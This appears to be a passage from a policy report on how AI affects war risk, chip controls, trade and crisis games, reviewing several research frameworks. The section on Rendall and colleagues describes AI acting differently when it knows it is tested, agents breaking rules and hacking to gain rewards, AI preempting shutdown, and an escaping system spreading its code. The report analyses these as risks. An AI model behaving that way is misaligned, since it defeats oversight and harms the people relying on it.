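| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
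| Instalments | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Yes, if m is at least V |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held in escrow | Yes, if m is at least V |

The examples for sunk costs and instalments come from older research on how states show they are willing to fight. Such spending doesn't show restraint, because an aggressive state has more reason to spend the money. If V is 80 and c is 20, a restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid an attack, while an aggressive state would pay up to 100 because it would also keep its chance of gaining 80. Any price high enough to put off the aggressive state would therefore also put off the restrained one.

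A penalty for breaking the promise deters A if it is at least as large as the prize. With a penalty of 80, even an aggressive A gains nothing by using its power, so B doesn't need to know which type it faces. With a penalty of 50, an aggressive A would make the promise, break it later and still gain 30, so B would learn nothing from the promise. If B would lose 100 by being dominated, it would attack whenever it thought the chance that A was aggressive was above 20 per cent.

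A pledge reveals A's type only if an aggressive state would rather fight at once than hold overwhelming power without using it, for instance because it fears that B will catch up. With the same numbers, the penalty must be at least 100, and holding back must leave the aggressive state at least 20 worse off. That state then refuses to make the pledge and B attacks it, so the pledge averts war only when A is restrained.

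Patell and Guest also consider what happens if a restrained A turns aggressive, perhaps after an election, when B has already decided not to attack. B will hold off only if the chance of this change is no more than c divided by B's loss, or 20 per cent here. They say such a change can undo the pledge that works in their basic model. By the model's algebra, however, a penalty at least as large as the prize would restrain the new leaders too. The danger arises when the penalty is smaller, or when the new leaders value domination more than expected.

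The prize could also grow faster than any penalty. A sum that seems huge today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger, and a state that dominated the world might not care about its reputation. Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that don't depend on reputation. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that its hosts could seize or destroy them if it broke its promises. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack two targets at once. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties, since United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

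The model sets the highest bar for promises because it assumes B is certain that A will gain overwhelming power. A real rival would be unsure whether AI could give anyone such power, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would use it. If the rival puts each of these at 80 per cent, assuming the previous ones are true, its chance of being dominated is 51 per cent. An imperfect promise could be enough to prevent an attack. If it reduced the last estimate to 30 per cent, the chance of being dominated would fall to 19 per cent, just below the 20 per cent at which the rival would attack.

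A country can also make itself harder to attack. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and defending AI infrastructure, along with a mutual pledge not to strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. This conflicts with MAIM, which warns against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. In the formula for preventive attack, protection lowers q, the chance that an attack works, but may raise p, the rival's fear of domination. If protection halves q, an attack becomes less attractive unless p doubles. The most dangerous time is probably during construction, when the rival can see the protection being built but could still attack successfully.

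### Does trade prevent war?

Liberal theorists have long argued that trade restrains war because both sides would lose business by fighting. In statistical studies in the 1990s, John Oneal and Bruce Russett found fewer military disputes between states that traded more. Katherine Barbieri, using different measures, found that extensive economic ties could make disputes more likely. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since states that expect to fight may choose to trade less.

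The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile these results in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that the effect of depending on trade varies with how much trade a state expects in future. A dependent state has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but it has a reason to fight before it grows weaker if it expects to be cut off.

Suppose trade is worth 40 points to a state while it lasts, but a cut-off is worth −60 because the state no longer makes the goods itself. War is worth −20, and peace without any trade is worth 0. If trade has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, peace is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60, or 30. The state is then 50 points better off at peace than at war, compared with 20 points if it had no trade. If the chance falls to 30 per cent, peace is worth −30 and the state prefers war. Dependence on trade strengthens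 the state's reason for peace when the chance is above 60 per cent and weakens it when the chance is lower. Below 40 per cent, dependence makes the state prefer war.

Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets in July and effectively stopped the shipments. Japan's leaders saw their stocks running down and attacked the United States in December. But the United States had acted because Japanese troops, already at war in China, had moved into southern Indochina. The embargo therefore helps explain the timing of the attack better than it explains Japan's expansion.

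Both arguments apply to Taiwan. A war would probably stop the island's chip factories and bring sanctions, so China has a lot to lose. However, it has less to lose than it once did, because American controls already keep it from buying many of the best chips made there. If Beijing came to expect a ban on ordinary chips as well, trade would restrain it even less.

Copeland's argument is still weaker here than in the Japanese case. Japan could capture oil fields in South-East Asia and pump the oil. If China captured Taiwan's chip factories, it would still need Dutch machines and American software to keep them up to date, so war would be a poor way to restore its chip supply.

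A Chinese government that thought it was losing the AI race might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the United States by cutting off its supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja mention blocking the supply of chips as a form of sabotage. A blockade is less attractive if Chinese companies also need Taiwan's chip factories, so mutual dependence on Taiwan gives the island some protection.

Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, so chips are not the main reason for the dispute. China's leaders might fight over the island's political status whatever happened to trade. Rendall and colleagues claim only that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. American chip factories could reduce the harm from a blockade, and so Beijing's reason to impose one. But they could also make Washington less willing to defend the island, so their overall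 effect on the risk of war is unknown.

### How war changes racing and industry

War gives armies evidence that exercises can't provide. In Ukraine, both sides have seen which drones survive jamming and changed their designs accordingly. Both can also train better software on battlefield recordings. Other countries then copy what works, including some that had no plans to race. The number of people using the Pentagon's Maven system doubled in the same year as the campaign against Iran, although the Pentagon might have expanded it anyway.

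These lessons are mostly about existing weapons. A war over trenches and supply roads provides little evidence about whether AGI is close or would decide a war. Such a war is more likely to affect the AGI race through politics and budgets. A frightened government may spend more on AI of every kind, or move engineers and money from long-term research to weapons it needs soon.

Wars also use up munitions. Suppose each of the 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign took one missile, and factories made 100 missiles a day (an invented figure). Those 38 days would have used up 130 days of production. Faster targeting makes such a shortage worse unless production also speeds up. For a while, the country would be less able to start a second war, but also to deter one.

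A shortage also changes what industry makes, because armed forces turn to cheaper drones and governments pay civilian factories to produce them. Both Russia and Ukraine build many of their drones with Chinese parts, so the war has given China influence over how fast each can rearm.

Sanctions link war and economic competition. A government that expects sanctions can prepare for them before it fights, as Russia did by building its own payment system. Each use of sanctions may therefore make the next threat of sanctions less likely to prevent a war.

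A crisis can also lead to cooperation. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a game-theoretic model of the AGI race to include dangers such as misuse and misalignment. Root concludes that these dangers could create the conditions for cooperation to stop the technology from spreading. Governments may need a frightening event to take the dangers seriously, but they can't count on a crisis to stop escalating once it has had that effect.

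### One chip control, followed through every interaction

Suppose the United States again bans sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and persuades its partners to enforce the ban. The table shows how this would affect the risk of war, except where it mentions accidents.

| Interaction | What the ban would do | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Economic competition on racing | Give Chinese developers less compute for a few years | Lower risk of accidents if American developers use the lead to take more care |
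| Economic competition on racing | Give China more reason to make its own chips | Unknown |
| Racing on escalation | Increase China's fear of being dominated | Higher |
| Racing on escalation | Reduce America's fear of being overtaken | Lower, unless the lead becomes a monopoly that America would fight to keep |
| Economic competition on escalation | Reduce the trade that China expects to lose in a war | Higher |
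| Racing on economic competition | Prompt China to restrict rare earths or other metals | Unknown |
| Escalation on economic competition | Leave Washington with less to threaten in a crisis | Higher |
| Escalation on racing | Limit how fast Chinese forces could train AI on lessons from a war | Unknown |

One large effect can outweigh several small ones, so it would be a mistake to count the entries. The size of the first effect depends on how many chips the ban stops. If Beijing continues to discourage its developers from buying the H200, a new ban would remove hardly any compute and do little to slow China. Beijing would still see the ban as a sign that Washington intended to hold China back, which could increase its fears.

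Stopping smuggled chips or restricting chipmaking machines would probably remove more compute and so have a better chance of slowing China's military AI, but it would also give Beijing more reason to fear falling behind. Such controls may also make Chinese progress harder to observe. Nvidia has records of the chips it sells legally, but American analysts have to estimate how many China smuggles or makes. A larger error in that estimate makes Washington more likely to see a dangerous project where there is none, or to miss a real one.

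The unknown effects depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. If China can soon make good chips, it will be less afraid of the next cut-off, but Washington will have lost some influence over it. If it can't, it will stay behind and remain vulnerable. A restriction on metals could hurt American weapons production or lead both governments to negotiate. A shortage of compute might slow the Chinese army's learning in wartime, or affect only civilian companies if the army has first claim on the chips.

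When announcing the ban, Washington could reduce some of the danger by listing the chips it covered and promising to leave ordinary ones alone. Chinese leaders would then have less reason to expect a complete cut-off. Washington could also promise not to use AI to threaten China's survival. Neither step would require giving up much compute, though Beijing might doubt both promises after the frequent changes in American policy since 2022.

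A small increase in China's fear matters only if China is already close to acting. China is probably far from starting an open war with a nuclear power. It is much closer to sabotage, which takes fewer resources and is easier to deny. Tighter controls are therefore more likely to lead to Chinese cyberattacks on American data centres than to an invasion of Taiwan.

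## Which existing frameworks put the parts together?

Working through one chip ban took eight separate judgements, and a government makes many such decisions. Several research groups have tried to provide a more general method. Their starting points are a map of everything that military AI might affect, a theory of what wins battles, a technique from safety engineering, an argument about the dangers of racing, and games in which people act out a crisis. None of their frameworks passes all four tests: covering racing, escalation and economic competition; explaining how they interact; avoiding counting one cause twice; and making claims that evidence could refute. Broad frameworks tend to make claims that evidence could not refute, while precise ones tend to leave out at least one of the three topics.

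### RAND Europe's map of strategic effects

The framework that Black and colleagues built for the British government in 2024 is the broadest. They had four weeks, in which they reviewed about 200 sources and interviewed more than 50 officials and experts. They thought that predictions about the technology would probably be wrong, so they mapped what could happen instead. An official could use the map in five steps:

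1. Decide what kind of effect is at issue. It may be general, such as the safety of AI systems, specific to armed forces, or tied to one subject, such as nuclear deterrence. Consider what could delay it, such as a shortage of skilled staff.
2. Choose a country and list what AI does to its raw strength in four areas: society, the economy, the defence establishment and military capability. Mark each effect as a benefit, a harm or an unknown.
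3. List what AI does to the country's ability to use that strength. This includes making strategy, coordinating departments, using diplomatic and economic tools as well as military ones, and signalling its intentions to others.
4. Repeat the exercise for situations that range from cooperation to conflict: building alliances, deterrence, a crisis, conventional war, nuclear war and making peace.
5. Combine the results for all countries into an effect on the international system. Then go back to the second step, because a change in the system alters what each country competes for.

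Suppose Britain is thinking of buying an American AI system that plans military operations. The system would improve Britain's military capability but make its forces depend on a foreign company. British commanders could compare more plans before choosing one, though a rival might see the purchase as preparation for war. Sharing a system would strengthen the alliance with Washington in peacetime, but Britain could lose the system in a crisis if Washington suspended access, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. If other countries bought similar systems in response, Britain might end up with no advantage.

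The map is useful because it makes the buyer consider more than performance in battle. It covers racing, escalation and economic competition, and Black and colleagues stress the feedback loops between them. For example, a government that adapts well to AI gets better at making policy, which helps it adapt further, while one that adapts badly falls further behind. But an official who fills in the whole map still has to decide which effects are larger.

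Some of the entries also describe opposite effects. Black and colleagues list the possibilities that AI will lift millions of people in emerging economies out of poverty and that automation will hold those economies back by making cheap labour less valuable. Each could be true of different countries, but no outcome could show that the two claims together were wrong.

To rank the issues, they graded how much harm each could do. A "significant" issue could put a country at a disadvantage in hostile activity short of war, a "severe" one could do so in a conventional war, and a "catastrophic" one could threaten its existence. Ten issues made the priority list, including economic disruption, deepfakes, AI-enabled repression, armed groups with new weapons, and AGI that doesn't share human goals. The grades leave out likelihood, so an official with money for one programme couldn't use them to decide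 whether to try to prevent a catastrophe with a one in ten chance of happening or another with a one in 10,000 chance.

The list may also count one cause several times. Three of the ten issues are the balance between attack and defence, how conflicts escalate, and effects on nuclear weapons, which Black and colleagues describe as interlinked. If AI made surprise attacks easier, that one change would worsen all three.

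They attribute the deep uncertainty they found to not knowing how fast AI will improve or how well organisations such as defence ministries will absorb it. Even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would therefore leave much of the uncertainty in place. They offer the ranking as a first version for others to revise as the evidence improves. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, still takes this approach and argues that social, organisational and cultural factors will shape how far AI upsets the military balance.

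A framework is easier to check when it measures readiness instead of risk. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) sorts the possible effects of AGI into shifts in economic and military power between states, and shifts of power to individuals or to AI systems. It then assesses how well European governments follow AI progress, how much leverage Europe has, and how robust its policies are, and concludes that Europe is underprepared. Readers can check parts of this assessment against data, such as the finding that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. But readiness alone doesn't show how much risk a country faces, because a country can be well prepared for a danger that never occurs.

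### Four competitions within a war

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six co-authors at RAND focus on the fighting itself. They divide war into four competitions: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber attack versus cyber defence. They assess how AI would change each one, then combine the results.

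The contest between quantity and quality has the clearest mathematics. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's example of 300 advanced fighter jets against 950 cheap drones, in which each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The RAND team uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. It measures a force's strength as the lethality of each aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft:

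Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 300 left. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Three times as many aircraft can therefore make up for a ninefold disadvantage in quality. Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly a ninefold advantage in quality over the American Mustang in 1945, and the RAND team thinks that is about the most either side can expect against an advanced rival.

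Extra aircraft used to be expensive because each one needed a trained pilot. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or training flights, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If the 300 jets cost as much as J-20s, the 950 drones would cost about a third less than the jets they defeated. With equal budgets, each jet would have to be about 22 times (4.7²) as lethal as a drone for its side to win.

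These results assume that every aircraft can join the fight at the same time. If distance or jamming breaks the battle into a series of duels, strength rises in proportion to the number of aircraft, not its square. The jets would then have a strength of 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950 for the drones, and would win easily. The case for cheap drones therefore depends on an air force's ability to get them to the same place at the same time.

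The RAND team expects AI to help the side that is hiding at least as much as the side trying to find it. AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than any analyst, but an army could also use it to coordinate decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. Combining data from many sensors is also difficult because the number of possibilities grows very quickly. If three sensors each detect the same ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the detections, and every decoy adds more. Software can often find a good answer without checking them all, so the more convincing argument is that no computer can analyse information the sensors never collected.

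The team expects less change in command. AI could let one headquarters direct everything, or let swarms of drones make their own decisions, but headquarters and units at the front will still each know things the other doesn't. The team therefore expects armies to keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the goal and local ones decide how to reach it. In cyber conflict, it thinks AI could eventually favour defenders by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws. However, an attacker who took over the AI guarding a network would also control the network.

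The team combines the four assessments and advises American forces to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. It thinks the advantage might go to the side that reorganises best, which may not be the United States or the side with the best algorithms. The four recommendations partly support one another. For example, cheap drones can serve as decoys, and a swarm that can decide locally still works when the enemy jams its radio links. But mass also makes cyber defence more important, because a flaw in software shared by a thousand drones could disable them all.

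This framework is much easier to test against evidence than RAND Europe's. Air forces can test whether decoys fool AI sensors, and engineers can count the flaws in AI-written software. Its weakness is coverage, because the four contests help explain who wins a war but not why one starts or how governments use trade as a weapon. An analyst could still use its results to study those subjects. If hiding keeps its advantage, submarines and mobile missile launchers are safer, and governments have less reason to fear a first strike. If mass wins battles, countries with large factories gain, as do those that supply parts for other countries' drones.

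### Pathways from hazard to harm

Safety engineers often trace the steps by which a danger could become a disaster. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this for six AI risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control over AI; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

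The user names a hazard (a possible source of harm), an event that releases it, and the consequence, then draws the steps that connect them. For cyber attacks, the hazard is a model that can break into computer systems, the event is an attack, and one consequence is damage to critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Each step can have its own safeguard. A developer can limit the model's capabilities, a power company can strengthen its defences, and a government can prepare to restore power quickly.

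Chin also describes each risk by seven characteristics. The table compares cyber attacks with geopolitical conflict.

| Characteristic | What the user decides | Cyber attack | Geopolitical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone means to cause the harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI does harm by working or by failing | Working | Varies |
| Entity | Whether people or AI systems cause it | Varies | Varies |
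| Polarity | Whether one agent causes it or several do | One | Varies |
| Linearity | Whether it unfolds step by step or through feedback | Step by step | Feedback |
| Reach | Whether it harms outsiders | Mostly not | Yes |
| Order | Whether it is a direct or a knock-on effect | Direct | Knock-on |

The characteristics help the user choose safeguards. Checking customers' identities can stop people who intend harm, but it does little about harm that arises through feedback. For example, nobody planned the "flash crash" of May 2010. It happened when a single large sell order set off selling by high-speed trading algorithms. American shares lost almost $1 trillion in market value and recovered, all in less than half an hour.

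Chin found that geopolitical conflict didn't fit the method well. Chin names a destabilised geopolitical environment as the hazard and war as the consequence, and writes that the event "could be triggered by any event". One problem is that most of the other hazards are useful in themselves, whereas an unstable world is already bad. The instability also comes from the race between states rather than from anything a particular model does, so making the model safer would not remove it. And small events can lead to large wars in ways that are hard to predict.

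A pathway with "any event" in the middle can't be wrong, but it gives an official nothing specific to prevent. A narrower pathway is more useful. In the earlier example of the uncrewed patrol boat, the hazard is a boat that may fire without human approval, the event is that it mistakes a foreign drone for an attacker, and the consequence is an exchange of fire. A navy could require human approval before the boat fires near foreign vessels, and the two governments could set up a direct line for explaining mistakes. But officials would need a great many such pathways to cover the ways a war could start.

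The label "unintentional" is also doubtful, because it fits tension that grows out of a race nobody wanted but not a preventive attack or any other war that leaders choose.

Because Chin analyses the six risks separately, adding them up would count some harm twice. For example, international conflict is both a separate risk and a consequence of a cyber attack. Chin acknowledges that real risks are more connected, and gives the example of a race that leads an authoritarian government to use AI to hack an autonomous weapon. The method doesn't include probabilities, so it can't show which of the six risks matters most.

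### Losing the race, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues (2026) ask whether the United States should race to build superintelligence before China. They argue that this decision requires weighing three dangers together: the rival might win, the race might cause a war, and the winner might lose control of what it built. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. They call any analysis that ignores the third "drastically incomplete".

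Their case for the third danger begins with training, which rewards a system for doing what the trainer wants, although many different goals could produce the same behaviour. A system that behaves well in testing may behave differently once people rely on it, especially as the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested. They also cite investigations of incidents in the summer of 2026, including the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain rewards.

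The next step in the argument is that an AI system could achieve almost any goal more easily with more resources, and less easily after being switched off. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the realist theory of international relations, in which states seek power because it helps them survive, whatever else they want. People who feared such a system might try to shut it down, and the system might act first to stop them, which would create a security dilemma between people and a machine.

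James Fearon, who is also sceptical about AI and nuclear stability, objects that nobody can usefully define something that people, by hypothesis, cannot imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. This reply defeats the objection but doesn't show that the danger is large. They base that claim partly on a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Power-seeking AI need not be superintelligent or succeed in taking power, so the survey result is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

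The framework's strength is that it connects the dangers. Racing gives a rival a reason to attack and leaves developers less time for safety. Loss of control could also intensify the rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues cite a scenario in which an escaping system sends its code to weak governments and promises to help them dominate the world. All three dangers are likely to rise together, because a sudden acceleration in AI would make defeat more frightening, an attack more tempting and careful testing more difficult.

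A policy that reduces one of the three dangers may increase the others. Suppose that racing would cut the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 percentage points, but raise the chance of war by 2 points and of losing control by 10. If war and loss of control each count as a harm of 100, racing adds 12 to the expected harm from those two dangers, so it is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be a harm of more than 60. These invented numbers show why two people who agree about the technology could still disagree about racing. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as human extinction would favour racing, while someone who thinks it would be half as bad would oppose it.

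For the same reason, an agreement that protected the loser's independence would weaken the case for racing even if it did nothing to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues recommend that Washington work on safety both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that China doesn't yet seem to have joined. Their three dangers don't include economic coercion, so an official would have to add the effects of chip controls separately.

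### How crisis games work

A game can put all these pressures on the same people at once. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. They compete for researchers, compute and data as they try to build AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. To find patterns across the games, an independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

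RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and more structured. Participants play the president's most senior security advisers, meeting as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which participants first learn that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because it believes it has already built AGI. The participants discuss options prepared by their staff and recommend one to the president.

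*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four sessions in which other groups responded to a robot insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions, with 119 people, on a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had designed. RAND's Girven counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session.

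### What the games have found

The Intelligence Rising games often ended in something close to a preventive attack. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Players also used force earlier in some games, mostly over Taiwan, but the island didn't usually decide the outcome. Economic competition affected both racing and escalation, because chip supply disruptions slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

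Rival teams in the games often reached transformative AI at the same time, which counts against the usual picture of a race with one winner. Theft may be one reason, since stealing a model's weights or a rival's algorithms was among the most common events. Companies told governments that safety was a priority and then often neglected it. Cooperation usually required governments to step in, and players often deceived one another even after signing an agreement.

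The facilitators changed their minds too, becoming more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed that Western states would keep their autonomy. In the arithmetic above, such an agreement reduces the harm from losing.

In the Two Moonshots exercise, participants' recommendations depended on their assumptions. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took aggressive options more seriously, even ones that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to quickly verify a company's claim to have built AGI. These results are useful to an official because they identify the facts that would change the decision.

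### Why games can't provide probabilities

Intelligence Rising starts with conditions that resemble a race, and Two Moonshots starts with a Chinese decision to pursue AGI, so neither game can show how likely its starting conditions are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe scenarios as plausible but not necessarily likely, and Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

The number of sessions is also small. If none of six sessions ended in war, the true chance of war per session could still be as high as 39 per cent. Running more sessions would solve that problem, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations. But more sessions would only give a better estimate of how often war breaks out in the game. If the designers made a Taiwan crisis half as common, fewer games would end in war, but the real-world danger would not change.

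The players also aren't the leaders they represent. The Intelligence Rising facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Playing a Chinese leader is probably harder for most outsiders. In the games, China pursued risk reduction more consistently than the United States, which could reflect how China's government behaves or only how the players imagined it. The findings also come from the memories of facilitators who designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so they may have remembered the alarming games best.

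Games are better suited to comparisons. Organisers could give a randomly chosen half of the groups a direct line to the other side's leaders. If those groups escalated less often than the rest, that would be evidence that communication helps, at least among those players. RAND could also run Two Moonshots with and without a reliable test for AGI, to see how much the advice would change with better information.

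### What each framework covers and omits

The table applies the four tests to each approach. The second column shows how far it covers racing, escalation and economic competition.

| Framework | Coverage | Interactions | Risk of double counting | Exposure to evidence | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe's map (Black and colleagues) | All three | Identifies feedback loops, but not which effects are larger | High, because several priorities overlap | Weak | Likelihood |
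| Four competitions (Burdette) | Military side of racing | Only among the four contests | Moderate, because better AI affects all four | Good | Causes of war, economic coercion |
| Hazard pathways (Chin) | Racing and escalation, in outline | Few, because each risk has its own pathway | High, because conflict appears in more than one pathway | Good for narrow pathways, poor for war in general | Likelihood, economic coercion |
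| Triple risk (Rendall and colleagues) | Racing and escalation | Strong, including loss of control | Low if the user remembers that the three dangers rise together | Mixed | Economic coercion, numerical weights |
| Crisis games (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Predd and colleagues) | All three in Intelligence Rising, less in Two Moonshots | Strong, because players face everything at once | Low, because one breakthrough affects the whole game | Weak for forecasts, better for comparisons | Likelihood, the behaviour of real leaders |

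## Can the combined risk be estimated in numbers?

Most existing frameworks leave out likelihood, so officials can't use them to work out whether a policy makes war more or less probable. Analysts can put numbers on the combined risk, but the totals aren't very reliable, because great powers rarely fight one another and most of the inputs are guesses. Comparisons between policies are more useful. For example, the same arithmetic can show that a policy would slow racing but still raise the risk of war, and can identify which guess that result depends on.

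### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

A multiplicative risk model splits a harmful outcome into steps and multiplies their probabilities or rates. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to build one for AI and war. It covers all conflicts except direct war between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars, in which great powers arm opposing sides. It examines whether these conflicts matter much less than great-power war as a source of catastrophe, or are within a factor of ten of it.

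One of their formulas follows a particular conflict as it grows:

Great-power wars = C × I × E × (1 − D)

- C is the number of smaller conflicts that great powers might plausibly join, for example because an ally is fighting.
- I is the chance that great powers back opposing sides.
- E is the chance that their involvement escalates towards a direct confrontation.
- D is the chance that governments manage to calm it down.

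Suppose there are ten such conflicts a year, I is 30 per cent, E is 5 per cent and D is 90 per cent. The result is 10 × 0.3 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.015, or one great-power war every 67 years on average. This is an expected number of wars because C is a number of conflicts, although Kempkey and colleagues call it a probability of great-power war given a smaller conflict.

If D falls from 90 to 80 per cent, the risk doubles, because governments fail to calm one crisis in five instead of one in ten. This sensitivity matters when interpreting the Cold War, which produced dozens of proxy wars but no war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues think that E was high and that good crisis management prevented such a war. Between 1977 and 1984, for instance, American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and staff had to check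 each one. Leaders had hours to decide, direct lines to each other and a shared sense of where the nuclear limits lay. AI could weaken some of these protections.

A sceptic could read the same record as evidence that E was low. A high E with a very high D gives the same result as a low E with a moderate D, so counting the wars that didn't happen can't show which reading is right. The difference matters because only a high E gives much reason to fear that AI will make proxy wars more dangerous.

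The other formula covers effects at a distance:

Great-power wars = M × crises between great powers × chance that a crisis becomes a war

M is a multiplier for the instability that smaller conflicts cause. The war in Ukraine, for example, has led China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to share drone technology and battlefield lessons, which could worsen American relations with China without any clash between the two countries' forces. If smaller conflicts cause no instability, M is 1. With one crisis every two years and a 2 per cent chance that each becomes a war, the risk of war is 1 per cent a year if M is 1 and 1.2 per cent if M is 1.2.

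Adding the two results together would count some wars twice, because historical records, the obvious source for the number of crises, already include many crises that began in smaller wars.

### Likely to rise, but by how much?

Kempkey and colleagues don't put numbers into their formulas. They use British intelligence analysts' probability yardstick to judge how likely AI is to raise or lower each factor. On this yardstick, "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 per cent, "likely or probable" 55 to 75 per cent, and "highly likely" 80 to 90 per cent. The table gives their main judgements for a future with more capable AI.

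| Route to catastrophe | What AI and smaller wars would do |
|---|---|
| Proxy wars | Likely to raise I and E, somewhat likely to lower D |
| Distrust and shifting alliances | Likely to raise M |
| Testing AI weapons in battle | Somewhat likely to raise M |
| Terrorists learning skills in war zones | Highly likely to make attacks succeed more often, unlikely to cause more attempts |
| AI help with planning attacks | Likely to raise both attempts and success |
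| AI help with coordination between armed groups | Realistic possibility of more attempts, more success and greater severity |
| Loss of control over AI | Plausible, but too speculative to rate |

Several of the judgements about war are described as "somewhat likely", a phrase that is not on the yardstick and so has no numerical range.

They acknowledge a bigger limitation, that the ratings concern the direction of a change and not its size. Someone could be 85 per cent sure that AI will raise E without knowing whether it will go from 5 per cent to 5.1 or to 20. The risk of war would rise by 2 per cent in the first case and fourfold in the second. The British yardstick works well for events that either happen or don't, such as a country invading its neighbour this year.

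The evidence behind the ratings is also uneven. On terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and reports that cartel members joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare. But as they point out, the attacks increased before cartel members reportedly joined the legion, so the Ukrainian training can't explain the rise. Fighters have so far brought home only human skill, and Kempkey and colleagues have to infer that AI capabilities will spread the same way.

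Kempkey and colleagues find the claim that smaller wars matter much less "poorly supported" for both great-power war and terrorism. They give good reasons to study smaller wars, but their original question was about a factor of ten. They leave that question open, since they estimate neither the size of the effects nor the risk from great-power conflict.

### Five causes that keep reappearing

Kempkey and colleagues found five variables that affect several of these routes at once.

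| Variable | Effect on a particular conflict | Effect on relations between great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | Disinformation makes it harder to negotiate a way out | Deepfakes and false reports erode trust |
| Time to decide | Autonomous weapons leave less time for human judgement | A crisis outruns diplomacy |
| Perception of threat | Great powers are more willing to intervene | Tension is higher even between crises |
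| Spread of AI capability | Better-armed groups fight wars that attract outside powers | Lessons from the battlefield shift the military balance |
| Erosion of norms | Governments find it easier to arm proxies and use force | Crises begin more often |

They argue that governments should study these variables first because improving one could make several dangers less likely. This makes sense if the variables are equally easy to change, but a treaty that kept one kind of weapon out of one proxy war might be easier to get than better information everywhere.

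The shared variables also make the combined risk harder to calculate. Kempkey and colleagues model each route separately, without interactions. They warn that this understates the risk where routes reinforce one another and overstates it where routes have a common cause.

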